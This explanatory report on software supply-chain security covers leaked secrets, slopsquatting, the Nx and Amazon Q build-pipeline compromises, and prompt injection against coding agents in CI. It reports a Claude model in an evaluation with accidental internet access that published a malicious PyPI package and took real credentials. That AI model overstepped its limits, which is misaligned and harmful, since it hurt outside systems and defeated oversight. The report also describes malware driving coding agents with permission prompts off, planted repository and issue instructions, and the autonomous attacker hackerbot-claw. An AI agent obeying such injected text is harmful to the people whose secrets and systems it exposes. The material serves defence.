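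These scans can't show whether the problem is growing. The earlier *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns et al., 2023) found secrets in 8.5 percent of images, but selected and counted them differently. None of the three studies separated images with AI-written Dockerfiles from the rest. AI's influence is clearer in the types of keys that leak. Of Pagani and Ivanov's 199 working keys, 81 were for OpenAI, Hugging Face or Anthropic, and Flare found almost 4,000 AI keys in its month of images. These counts reflect how many programs now use AI services, whether or not AI wrote their Dockerfiles.

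AI can also help find secrets that have no standard format. Pagani and Ivanov had another 695,376 strings that might have been passwords, far too many to check by hand. In a test on 100 examples, Claude Opus 5 recognised 96 percent of the real secrets. Sending every string to an outside company would have exposed live credentials, so they used Claude's answers on a smaller set to train a small model that runs offline. It recognised 94 percent in the same test.

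### What to do after a leak

If the bookshop finds its cloud key in a public repository, the owner should revoke the key before editing any files, because automated programs search GitHub for new keys and may already have copied it. Any copies will work until the provider cancels the key, even if the owner deletes the line from the repository.

Revoking a leaked key breaks every program that uses it. Some providers allow two keys at once, so the owner can rotate keys by creating a new one, switching the programs over and revoking the old one within minutes. If the switch would take hours and the leaked key can delete databases, revoking it immediately is less risky, even if that takes something like an order page offline for a few hours.

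Next, the owner should check the provider's access logs for anything the bookshop didn't do. A thief may have used the key to create another account or key, which will keep working after the leaked key is revoked. The owner also has to replace any secrets that the leaked key gave access to. A key that gives access to Terraform's state file, for example, may have exposed the database password too.

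Cleaning the history is worthwhile only after that. A tool such as `git filter-repo` can remove the secret from every old version in the repository, but this gives all later commits new identifiers. Colleagues have to download the repository again, or one of them may push the old history back. The bookshop must also rebuild any image that contains the secret and delete the old one from the registry. These steps don't remove the secret from copies that belong to other people. After Chen and colleagues reported the leaking skills, most of the developers removed their hardcoded credentials, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a repository.

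Many people remove an exposed secret without revoking it. About a quarter of the developers in Flare's scan deleted the exposed key within two days, but in most cases the key still worked. (Flare states in its summary that 75 percent failed to revoke their keys, but doesn't explain where this number comes from.) GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and over 64 percent still worked in January 2026. The share had been nearly 70 percent a year earlier, so owners had disabled fewer than one in ten of the remaining secrets in that year. GitGuardian estimates that about 10 percent of working secrets are low-risk, such as keys for test systems, which is far too few to explain the delay.

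A more likely reason is that nobody knows what revoking a secret will break. The same password may be in a build system, two repositories, a container image and a colleague's settings. When GitGuardian examined data stolen from nearly 7,000 machines, including many pipeline runners, it found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. A list of which programs use each key would make revoking them much less frightening, and the bookshop could write one in an afternoon.

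The bookshop could also store fewer keys. Docker (2026) announced in July that GitHub workflows can now log in to Docker with a short-lived token for each run, using the OpenID Connect method that already works for cloud providers. The feature is limited to paying organisations and certain open-source projects. It would let the bookshop's pipeline push images without a stored Docker password, but the pipeline would still have to keep the temporary token out of the image.

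## Packages that AI models invent and attackers register

Malicious code that runs during a job can still use a token that expires after that job, and builds run a lot of code written by strangers. The bookshop's Dockerfile, for example, installs every library listed in `requirements.txt`. If an AI model wrote that file, it may list a library that the model invented, and an attacker may have published a package under that name.

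### From an invented name to code in the build

Suppose the bookshop wants its program to read the price lists that suppliers send as PDF files. A coding agent adds a library that has a plausible name but that nobody has published. The install command searches for it on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, finds nothing and fails. Somebody loses a few minutes correcting the name.

The mistake becomes dangerous if the model gives other people the same invented name. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can therefore ask popular models ordinary programming questions, note which nonexistent packages they recommend, and publish malicious code under those names. When the next developer follows the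 suggestion, the install command will succeed and download the attacker's code.

When an AI model invents a package, researchers call the mistake package hallucination. An attacker who registers the invented name is slopsquatting, a term coined by Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). Slopsquatting is a variant of typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a misspelling of a real package's name and waits for someone to make that typo.

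Some packages run a script during installation, while others do nothing until a program imports them. In the bookshop's corrected Dockerfile, `pip install` is the only instruction that can read the package server's token, so a malicious installation script could read it too. The script would also run as root, because the Dockerfile switches to an ordinary account only afterwards. If a workflow job installs the same libraries to run the tests, the script could use the job's GitHub token and any cloud credentials it holds. After the build, the package stays in the image and runs as part of the order service, which has the database password.

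### How often models invent packages

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models released by mid-2024 invented packages. According to Churilov's summary of their results, the models wrote 576,000 code samples. Commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the packages they referred to, and open models invented 21.7 percent. Together they produced 205,474 distinct invented names.

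Some sources still cite a figure of 19.7 percent from the same study, for example *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026). This seems to be an average over all 16 models. It is so close to the 21.7 percent for open models that most of the results in it must come from those models, so it is not a good estimate for commercial ones.

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and published the results in May. About half of the 39,969 prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. The table shows the rates as revised in November.

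| Model | Invented share of packages mentioned | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

The best of these models did no better than the best one from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, which invented 3.59 percent. The improvement is among open models, but the test included only one, DeepSeek V3.2, and smaller ones may still be much worse. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in the first column and the lowest in the last, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5 percent of the prompts.

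The rates also depend on what people ask. Together, the five models invented 2 to 3 percent of packages when answering Stack Overflow questions and about 5 percent when answering model-written questions. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make the measured rates too low. On the other hand, Churilov tested the models without tools. A coding agent that tries to install a package nobody has published gets an error and can correct itself, but it gets no such error once an attacker has registered the name.

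### How Churilov corrected the first results

In May, Churilov reported rates of 4.62 to 6.10 percent. The November revision lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, mostly because the first version had counted correct code as a mistake.

In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the package's name. For example, programs import the image library Pillow with `import PIL`. The first version treated such import names as package names and counted some of them as invented packages. It also checked names against package lists from 2025, so it missed packages that had appeared since.

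For the revision, Churilov removed the import names of about 1,150 common packages and checked the remaining names against the live registries. Churilov looked up each name with two services, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as nonexistent only if all the results agreed. Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the date the model suggested it, because a package registered in June did not yet exist when a model suggested it in April.

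Churilov removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions counted as invented for Claude Haiku 4.5, leaving 1,098. Of those removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 belonged to packages that had existed all along, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. Rarer import names probably remain in the count, so the true rates may be a little lower.

Churilov revised the number of package names that all five models invented from 127 to 104. The figure of 127 was wrong even by the earlier method, which gives 139 on Churilov's stored data. Articles from before November quote 127 and an estimate, which Churilov no longer supports, that attackers could register 53 of those names.

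### Names that every model invents

The 104 names shared by all five models are under 5 percent of the 2,282 distinct names in the revised data, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42 percent. An attacker who registered one of them could catch users of all five models. A registry could remove a large part of the problem by blocking about a hundred names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its existing list of prohibited names and its naming rules ruled out many of the names in the first version. Four of the npm names are also safe because their prefix belongs to the organisation behind the Ember web framework.

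Churilov suggests that models invent the same package names because they learned from the same tutorials, which often call a package by its import name or a nickname. More than half of the shared names differ by one character from the name of a registered package. If that explanation is right, one AI company retraining its own model won't stop other models from inventing the same names.

Few people seem to be registering the invented package names so far. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1 percent, had been registered. One contained malware, which npm removed. Another was empty, and a third was a placeholder that its owner described as a reservation. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22, so some of those may also be malicious.

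The list of shared names was public for most of that time because Churilov had uploaded it by mistake the day after reporting it privately to PyPI. This made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. Somebody registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1 percent of each group. But the groups were so small that the comparison could reliably have detected only a rise as large as from about 1 percent to 10 percent.

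Churilov also found that at least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. This is limited evidence of slopsquatting, because the attackers may have chosen the names to catch typing mistakes, and the models may have learned them from public code or from articles about the malware. Thirteen of the names are on npm, which now holds them so that nobody else can publish under them. The ten on PyPI are more worrying if outsiders can register them again.

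### Why checking that a package exists isn't enough

The usual advice, to check that a suggested package exists before installing it, does not protect against a name that an attacker has already registered. The check catches only names that nobody has registered, and the install command would have failed on those anyway.

It also passes when the name belongs to a harmless package that does something else. The library `tabula-py` extracts tables from PDF files, but a model may suggest installing it with `pip install tabula`. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, found that `tabula` is an unrelated tool for formatting plain-text tables, last updated in 2012. The confusion probably comes from the import statement, because programs load `tabula-py` with `import tabula`. If the library is missing, Python reports that there is no module named `tabula`, so installing a package with that name seems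 the obvious fix.

Schipper took the example from *Names Can Hurt* by Raj and Sahu (2026), who built a detector for suspicious packages and ran it on code generated by small open models. It flagged names 179 times, and PyPI had a package with the flagged name in 90 of those cases. Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the invented packages already exist as "squats or low-quality lookalikes".

That conclusion is too strong. Their software collects names from import statements as well as install commands, and 36 of the 90 flags were for `pil`, but `import PIL` is the correct way to use Pillow. The software uses a list to translate import names into package names, but only when PyPI has no package under the import name. PyPI has an old package called `pil`, so the software doesn't translate that name. Many of the 90 flags may therefore repeat the mistake that Churilov later corrected. The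 flags are also not evidence of malice, since `tabula` was on PyPI more than a decade before anyone asked a language model for it.

Checking whether a package exists in a registry also raises false alarms. The line `import Service from '@ember/service'` is correct in a program built with Ember, but npm has no separate package called `@ember/service` because that module comes as part of a larger package. Schipper also checked 34 package names that coding agents had proposed on one laptop during August 2026. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was a tool that Schipper had written but never published.

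Asking a second model to check the first one's answer doesn't help much if the two are similar. When a small Llama model's code still contained flagged packages after a retry, Raj and Sahu passed the task to a larger Llama model, which produced clean code in only 14 of 85 cases. They recommend pairing models from different companies, but even that would be unreliable for the package names that all five models in Churilov's study invent.

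### Invented repositories and unclaimed names in documentation

Models can also get GitHub addresses wrong. An address contains both the owner's name and the project's, and people often remember only the project's. If a developer asks an agent to download a project by name, the model has to recall the owner or look it up. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave the wrong owner 92 percent of the time for ten projects that had recently become popular. Such projects may be too new to appear in a model's training data.

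An attacker could create a repository at an address that an AI agent wrongly guesses and put instructions for agents in it. Spira and colleagues did this in a controlled test of coding tools, including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. The tools downloaded the planted repository and carried out its instructions in 20 to 65 percent of trials, with 20 trials for each setup. The researchers got similar or higher rates with agent skills. Giving the agent the project's full address means it doesn't have to guess.

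Sometimes the wrong name is in the documentation. Many software companies publish a file called `llms.txt`, which explains a website or product to AI agents and often includes installation commands. If a company renames a package or lets a web address expire without updating the file, a stranger can claim the old name. Researchers at Pandex checked thousands of these files. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (2026), the files on 120 of 6,214 websites pointed to packages or web addresses that nobody owned. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* (2026) reports 237 such references. The articles give slightly different numbers of files, but the 120 websites and 237 references can both be right because one file may contain several dead references.

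Pandex registered some of the names and published test packages that sent a report when installed. The first report came within four minutes, and one from a Fortune 500 company came within the hour, followed by a few dozen more. An agent with accurate recall would be as exposed as a careless one here, because it would be following the vendor's own instructions.

### Demonstrated attacks and confirmed harm

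The experiments by Pandex and by Spira and colleagues show that these attacks can work on real tools, but not how often criminals use them. Some of the installations that Pandex counted, particularly those reported very early, may have come from security companies' scanners, which automatically download new packages to look for malware.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case with confirmed harm. During a test that had internet access by mistake, a Claude model found an unclaimed package name in a fictional company's setup instructions and published a malicious package under that name on PyPI. Within about an hour, the package had run on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, from which the model obtained working credentials. The name came from the test's documents, so this was not slopsquatting, but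 the case shows how quickly other machines may install a new package.

Other evidence of real attacks is weaker. Tom's Hardware mentions one case of somebody already using the documentation trick with real malware. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* reports that attackers are registering web addresses that models invent for well-known brands. Churchill gives a second-hand account of a near miss at the software firm Softjourn, where an agent recommended a malicious package under an invented name. The company requires a manual check of every package that an AI tool suggests, and the engineer noticed that the source repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads.

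None of these reports names a company that attackers broke into through a package name invented by a model. Such a break-in would be hard to recognise afterwards, because the project's files would show the bad package but not where its name came from. Slopsquatting is best treated as a proven method with very little documented damage so far.

### Controls on what a build can install

An agent can also check for bad package names before it installs anything. Raj and Sahu's detector first checks whether a package exists, then examines its name and registry entry. If a package looks suspicious, the agent tries again and eventually switches from a small model to a larger one. With this system, 228 of 300 tasks ended with no flagged packages. That figure is hard to interpret because about a third of the tasks were deliberately adversarial and the flags came from the same detector that guided the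 agent. On routine data-engineering tasks, the small model never ran out of attempts.

The detector's main weakness is that 82 percent of its decision rests on two facts, the number of maintainers and whether the entry links to GitHub. An attacker can easily add a link and a second account. *PackMonitor* (2026) instead tries to prevent invented names while the model is generating its answer. Spracklen and colleagues have since tried to train a model not to invent names, using the registry to determine which names are real. They acknowledge that this method counts an invented name as real if an attacker has already registered it. Any method that relies on a list of existing packages has this problem.

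A minimum-age rule makes the installer ignore anything published recently, such as in the past week. That gives other people time to find malware, and it would have stopped the package in the Softjourn story. The rule has to apply to each version separately. Hyrax (2026) describes an attack in June in which the first version of a package called `easy-day-js` was harmless and a malicious version followed 19 hours later. A tool that approved the first version and never checked again would have missed the malicious one. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions. An age rule doesn't help with `tabula`, which is old enough to pass any such rule.

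A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a fingerprint of its contents. A build that follows the lockfile strictly will reject any package that isn't listed or whose contents have changed. This protects well against later changes, including some malicious releases of real packages, but not against a package that was the wrong choice from the start. An agent that adds an invented package will normally update the lockfile too, and every later build will then install the attacker's code. But the lockfile change also makes the new package visible in the pull request, where a reviewer can ask why the project needs it.

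An approved internal registry gives the strongest protection of the four. Builds can install only packages that somebody at the company has accepted, so an invented name fails even if an attacker has published it on PyPI. The bookshop already has a private package server, but it won't help if it fetches any package it doesn't have from PyPI. Somebody would have to turn that off and approve each library by hand. For a small program with a handful of libraries, this takes an hour, with occasional approval requests afterwards. A company with thousands of packages would need staff or automated rules to keep up.

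The person who approves a package can also be fooled by a plausible name, so they should start from the project's own website or documentation and check which package it says to install. The bookshop should also block its build machines from connecting to PyPI directly. Otherwise, an agent whose installation fails could remove the setting that points `pip` to the private server, and the next build would download the package from PyPI.

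## Two compromises that began in a build pipeline: Nx and Amazon Q

Attackers can also publish malicious code under a real package's name, without relying on a model to invent one. In August 2025, somebody stole the publishing token for Nx, a build tool that JavaScript developers install about six million times a week, and released malicious versions of it. A month earlier, an outsider had put a destructive instruction into a release of Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant. Both attackers got in through the projects' build automation.

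### How a pull request title led to a stolen token

On August 21, the Nx team merged a small workflow to check that the titles of pull requests followed the project's format. The maintainers' security advisory, which CIRCL's *MAL-2025-41440* reproduces, traces the attack to this line:

```yaml
run: echo "Validating PR title: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
```

GitHub replaces the part in braces with the real title before passing the line to the shell, the program that executes the commands. The shell then treats the title as part of the script, the same mistake that allows SQL injection. If someone puts a command in the title, the shell runs it.

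The damage a stranger can do this way depends on the job's access. Workflows that test outside contributions normally use the `pull_request` trigger, which gives a job started from a stranger's copy of the repository a read-only token and no secrets. The Nx workflow used `pull_request_target`, which runs the job with the rights of the project's own repository. According to Strumpflohner's post-mortem for the company, *S1ngularity*, the repository also still had GitHub's old default of giving every workflow read and write access. GitHub changed that default in February 2023, but only for new repositories. A `permissions` setting in the workflow file would have overridden the old default.

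The title check had no access to the npm publishing token, but the workflow that released new versions of Nx did. The team had prevented outsiders from starting this workflow from their own copies of the repository. Maintainers could still start it manually, as could any program with a suitable GitHub token. The attacker prepared an altered version of the release workflow that sent the npm token to an outside address. The commands in the pull request title then used the title check's GitHub token to start the altered workflow inside Nx's own repository.

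| Eastern time, August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21st, 4:31 p.m. | The team merges the title check |
| 21st, 10:48 p.m. | Somebody warns on X that the workflow allows injection |
| 22nd, 3:45 p.m. | The team removes the workflow from the main branch |
| 24th, 4:50 to 5:11 p.m. | The attacker prepares the altered job, opens the pull request and deletes the record of the run |
| 26th, 6:32 p.m. | The first malicious versions appear on npm |
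| 26th, 8:30 p.m. | A user reports them on GitHub |
| 26th, 10:44 p.m. | npm removes most of them |

The team had therefore deleted the faulty workflow file two days before the theft. But `pull_request_target` uses the workflow in the branch that the pull request would change. (A branch is a parallel version of the repository's files.) Older branches of Nx still had the faulty file, and the maintainers believe the attacker chose one of them. GitHub Security Lab, GitHub's security research team, reported that two branches remained vulnerable after the fix.

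The maintainers had also underestimated the flaw. They understood that a title could run commands, but thought this couldn't expose any secrets because the title check had none. They overlooked the job's own token, which was enough to reach a workflow that did have a secret. Seven minutes after removing the faulty file, they turned on GitHub's scanner CodeQL, which reported no critical vulnerabilities. If CodeQL scanned only the main branch, as it normally does, it couldn't have found the file because it had already been removed.

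Nx's main branch also had protection rules that stopped the stolen GitHub token from being used to change it directly. The attacker didn't need to change it, because anyone with the npm token could publish from anywhere. The malicious packages lacked provenance, a signed record of which pipeline built a package. The maintainers could tell from this that the packages hadn't come from their pipeline, but npm still installs packages without provenance.

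Nx reports an exposure of four hours. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) gives about 5 hours 20 minutes, apparently because it counts the time until publishing access ended. Two companion packages stayed on npm until 6:20 the next morning, nearly twelve hours after their release. A rule against installing package versions less than a week old would still have blocked every malicious version.

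### What the malware took and how it used AI tools

The packages ran a script during installation. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), the script worked only on Linux and macOS and looked for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), settings files such as `.env`, and cryptocurrency wallets. It also copied the computer's environment variables.

The script then created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded everything there. It encoded the data three times with base64, which anyone can reverse. The attacker didn't need a server to receive the data, but other people could download it too.

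To find more files, the script checked whether the computer had the command-line versions of Claude Code, Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, it started them with permission requests turned off and prompted them to search the disk for files likely to contain keys or wallets and write a list of their locations. Ordinary code in the malware then read and uploaded the listed files. According to Snyk, this is probably one of the first documented cases of malware using AI coding tools to look for data.

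The AI tools probably gave the attacker only a modest advantage. A conventional program can also search for files called `.env`, and the script collected tokens and environment variables without any help from AI. Using the tools may have helped the malware avoid detection, because a scanner looking for suspicious code might miss a search request in plain English. Snyk's analysis shows what the malware instructed the tools to do, but not how often they did it.

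Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. Nx Console, an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code, downloaded the latest version of Nx just to check its version number, so opening the editor during those four hours was enough to run the malware. The script also added a shutdown command to the files that run whenever a user opens a terminal. According to the advisory on CIRCL, the command asked for the user's password and turned off the computer if the user entered it.

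Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises* reports that the first phase of the attack exposed more than 2,000 different secrets. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public, which exposed the code and secrets in them too.

### Whether AI wrote the faulty workflow

*GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack* (Houwing, 2025) reports that the pull request introducing the title check carries the line "Generated with Claude Code". *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack*, a personal blog post, quotes the same line. The line is good evidence that somebody used Claude Code for the pull request. Snyk more cautiously describes the contribution as "estimated" to be Claude Code's work.

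Claude Code probably wrote at least part of the workflow, but the maintainers haven't confirmed that it wrote the faulty line or chose the dangerous trigger. They don't mention in the post-mortem or the advisory whether AI helped to write the workflow. The mark doesn't show which lines the model wrote, what the developer asked for or whether anyone edited the result.

A person also had to approve the workflow, because all pull requests to Nx need explicit approval from at least one owner of the affected code, according to Strumpflohner. Houwing concludes that nobody involved recognised the danger, although GitHub's documentation for `pull_request_target` warns about it. The workflow did its job and would not have failed on an ordinary pull request title.

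People made this mistake before coding agents were common, so the Nx case can't show that AI makes it more often. Snyk compares Nx with a December 2024 attack on the Python package Ultralytics, which also began with text injected into a GitHub workflow. The Nx case shows how a plausible AI-marked file of a few lines can pass review and lead, five days later, to malicious releases of a widely used package.

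### Amazon Q and the token that could write

Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. On July 13, 2025, an outsider added a prompt to the extension's public repository with instructions for an AI agent to delete system files and cloud resources. Amazon unknowingly released the prompt four days later in version 1.84.0.

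AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the compromise to an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in the extension's configuration for CodeBuild, Amazon's service for building and testing software. The token gave write access to the repository, and the attacker used it to commit the malicious code. The release process then automatically included that code in the next version. AWS doesn't explain how the attacker got the token.

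A build job usually only needs to read the source code. If this one had used a read-only token, the attacker who stole it could only have read code that was already public. Some build jobs do have to change the code, for example to update a version number, but a project can do that in a separate job that never handles outside contributions.

The added code ran when a user opened the editor with the extension installed. It tried to pass the prompt to Amazon Q's command-line tool, which has the user's own access to the computer and possibly to a cloud account. According to Tenable's vulnerability entry *CVE-2025-8217*, a syntax error made the call fail. AWS reports that the code therefore changed nothing in its services or in customers' systems.

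That was luck, since no review or security check stopped the code. The faulty version was available for about six days before Amazon noticed suspicious activity. If the attacker had tested the code properly, the prompt could have reached the AI tool on many computers, though it's unclear whether the model would have followed it.

AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew version 1.84.0 and told customers to delete existing copies, including any they had modified. These steps dealt with this attack, but AWS's bulletin doesn't describe any new check on what goes into a release.

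This case is relevant because the product was an AI coding tool, although nothing in the bulletin suggests that AI wrote the CodeBuild configuration. Developers who had installed the tool received the attacker's instruction through a normal update, without accepting a bad suggestion or choosing a bad package.

### Keeping outside text away from secrets

In both the Nx and Amazon Q compromises, the attackers could influence a pipeline that had more access than its task needed. If outside input, such as a title, a comment, a branch name or code from a pull request, reaches a job that can write to the repository or read a secret, an attacker may be able to use that job's access.

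The bookshop could check pull request titles safely with this workflow:

```yaml
on:
  pull_request:
    types: [opened, edited, synchronize, reopened]

permissions: {}

jobs:
  check-title:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - name: Print the title
        env:
          PR_TITLE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}
        run: printf '%s\n' "$PR_TITLE"
```

The last three lines fix the injection. GitHub puts the title into an environment variable called `PR_TITLE`, and the script refers only to the variable's name. The shell parses the script's commands before it substitutes the title, so it prints any command in the title as ordinary text. A parameterised database query works in a similar way. The protection ends if a later step executes the variable's contents as code.

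The rest of the file limits the damage if somebody makes that mistake. The `pull_request` trigger keeps secrets away from strangers' contributions, and `permissions: {}` removes the job's rights to the repository. If a real title check needs to read a rules file from the repository, the developer can add `contents: read`.

The drawback is that a job with no write access can't comment on the pull request or label it, and projects often choose `pull_request_target` to do exactly that. Houwing advises against using that trigger at all. A project that has to use it should at least avoid running any code from the pull request and grant only the one permission the job needs.

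The release job needs separate protection. Nx kept its npm token as a repository secret, which workflows on any branch could use, so the attacker could run an altered release job and get the token. GitHub also lets a project attach a secret to an environment, a named deployment target with its own rules. The bookshop could store its secret in an environment called `release` that accepts only the main branch and requires a person's approval. A workflow on any other branch could not get the secret.

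Houwing also noticed that Nx made the token available to every step of its release job, so any build script in the job could have read it. Passing the token only to the final publishing step is safer and takes no extra work.

Nx has replaced the npm tokens it used for releases with npm's Trusted Publisher feature, which relies on the same OpenID Connect method as short-lived cloud logins. That alone might not have stopped this attack, because the altered job ran inside the real repository under the name of the real release workflow, and npm might have accepted it. Nx also now requires a maintainer to approve each release with a second login factor, which would have given the maintainer a chance to stop the malicious release. A team member must also approve any workflow run that an outside contributor's pull request would start.

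### Attackers still search for this mistake

More than a year after the Nx attack, somebody tried a similar trick on many projects at once. Owen (2026) explains in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* that the security company Radware found at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories. Each contained a shell command inside an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display, so a maintainer would have seen nothing unusual. A workflow that pasted the text into a script would have run the command.

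Most of the posts appeared within 43 minutes on September 1, 2026. Jornal 24 Horas' *Ataques em massa miram repositórios no GitHub; 61 atingidos em 1 hora* (2026) reports 67 in that period and six more soon afterwards. The attacker almost certainly used a program to post that quickly.

Radware found evidence in only two cases that the commands ran, and couldn't determine whether the attacker had changed any code. The other projects may have handled the text safely, or the commands may have run without leaving a trace. Such a campaign can be worthwhile for an attacker even with a low success rate, since posting a comment takes almost no effort and one successful attempt may yield a publishing token for a popular package.

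An earlier campaign did more damage. In late February and early March 2026, an AI agent called hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for workflows with privileged triggers or unsafe handling of outside text. Openwall (2026) reports that the agent compromised several well-known open-source projects. It also tried to attack the monitoring company Datadog, which found malicious issues and pull requests in two of its public repositories. Datadog gets nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, so its staff would have struggled to find these through manual review.

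Large organisations make the same mistake. According to UT Austin RSOC's *A free GitHub account was all it took* (2026), researchers found in June that anyone with a free GitHub account could have hijacked more than 300 repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google and Apache. The finding does not show that any were hijacked.

### What attackers will do for pipeline secrets

In the autumn of 2026, attackers used thousands of stolen GitHub accounts to collect secrets from pipelines. AI-written code didn't cause these thefts, because the attackers already had valid credentials and could add their own workflows.

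The GhostAction campaign first appeared in September 2025, when it took 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories. When it returned a year later, it added malicious workflows to 772 public repositories and targeted 2,577 secrets between August 31 and September 30, 2026, according to GitGuardian figures in The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026). By October 9, the security company Socket had found more than 500 accounts adding the workflow to tens of thousands of repositories.

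The attackers named the workflow "Security Audit". It took the repository's stored secrets and searched every earlier version of the code for keys that developers had since deleted. The attackers once used a single maintainer's account to add it to 318 repositories in 16 minutes. A reviewer could hardly have kept up, and the attackers didn't wait for approval before adding the file to the main version.

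A second campaign began on November 10. Its operator used 4,837 stolen accounts and opened harmless-looking pull requests in 61,764 repositories to test what each account could change. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports that the malware then ran in at least 1,806 repositories. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* later raised that count to 1,835. The security company SafeDep counted 8,093 repositories with malicious commits, including those where the malware never ran.

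An account with write access to a project lets its holder change the software that other people install, but this attacker used that access mainly to reach credentials. A stolen cloud key could expose a company's databases or let a thief rent expensive machines at the company's expense, and a stolen publishing token could lead to another attack like the one on Nx.

StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* found that the attacker usually tried to hide the theft by reversing the change and deleting the workflow run within a minute. GitHub numbers the runs in order, so a missing number is one of the few remaining signs. StepSecurity doesn't know how the attacker got the accounts' tokens. Some had belonged to the GitHub app of Fly.io, a hosting company, but StepSecurity found no evidence of a break-in at Fly.io.

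Safe handling of pull request titles wouldn't have helped against an attacker who could edit the workflows. Short-lived cloud logins help only partly, because the malware also collected cloud credentials while the job was running. It then tried to set up access to the victims' Amazon and Microsoft cloud accounts that would still work after the keys were changed. To limit this, the bookshop should allow its deployment job to update the order service but not to create users or roles.

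It could also require approval before any job gets the cloud login. The approver has to be someone other than the person whose account started the job. Otherwise, a thief with that account could approve the theft. A company with only one developer would need someone else to give the approval.

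## AI agents inside the pipeline that read text from strangers

A person can approve each deployment of the bookshop's order service, but approving every small job in the pipeline would take too long. Many projects now let a workflow start a coding agent for routine work, such as labelling a new bug report, usually with nobody watching. The agent reads text from strangers and often has access that they lack.

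Projects use agents in their pipelines because an ordinary script can check the format of a pull request's title but can't tell whether two bug reports describe the same fault. GitHub suggests its Agentic Workflows feature for sorting issues (the bug reports and requests that people post on a repository), finding out why a test run failed, and updating documentation. A developer writes the instructions in plain English, and GitHub's software turns them into a workflow that runs an agent such as Claude or Copilot.

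*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched the workflow histories of about 197,000 active GitHub projects in October and found that 6,345 of them, or 3.2 percent, had at some point contained a workflow that ran or set up a coding agent. The share was 7.9 percent among projects less than a year old and 2.6 percent among older ones. Judging by the workflow files, 38 percent of the current agent workflows review code, 34 percent sort issues and 6 percent write changes.

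The dataset leaves out projects with fewer than 300 commits, and it can't include agents that run on a vendor's servers instead of in a workflow. Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 44 percent of projects remove all their agent workflows within a year, though some may only have moved them to a shared file elsewhere.

### Instructions and outside text in one stream

Suppose the bookshop makes the order service's repository public and has an agent label new issues. For each issue, the workflow sends the model the bookshop's instructions, followed by the issue's title and text. A stranger reports a broken button and attempts a prompt injection by adding a sentence that asks the agent to post the job's environment variables in a comment. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in it reliably separates the bookshop's instructions from the stranger's, so the model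 may follow the added sentence.

Developers can prevent SQL injection and the mistake in the Nx title check by passing outside text to the database or shell separately from the commands. Language models have no equivalent separation. A developer can put markers around outside text and tell the model to treat it as data, but the model may still follow instructions in it.

The agent's job makes this harder. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a commenter who points out that the agent is meant to treat users' text as instructions. For example, a bug report may list the commands that reproduce the fault, and a good agent would run them.

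The stranger can also hide the request from people by putting it in an HTML comment, which most agents can still read because they receive the raw text of an issue. The bookshop's developer would then see only an ordinary report about a button, while the agent would also read the hidden request.

### What people hide on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 145 million GitHub items for hidden text addressed to AI. Nearly all the items were issues, pull requests and comments from the year to September 2026, and the rest were README files, the introductory pages of repositories. Outside the READMEs, they confirmed 2,281 cases, or 16 per million items.

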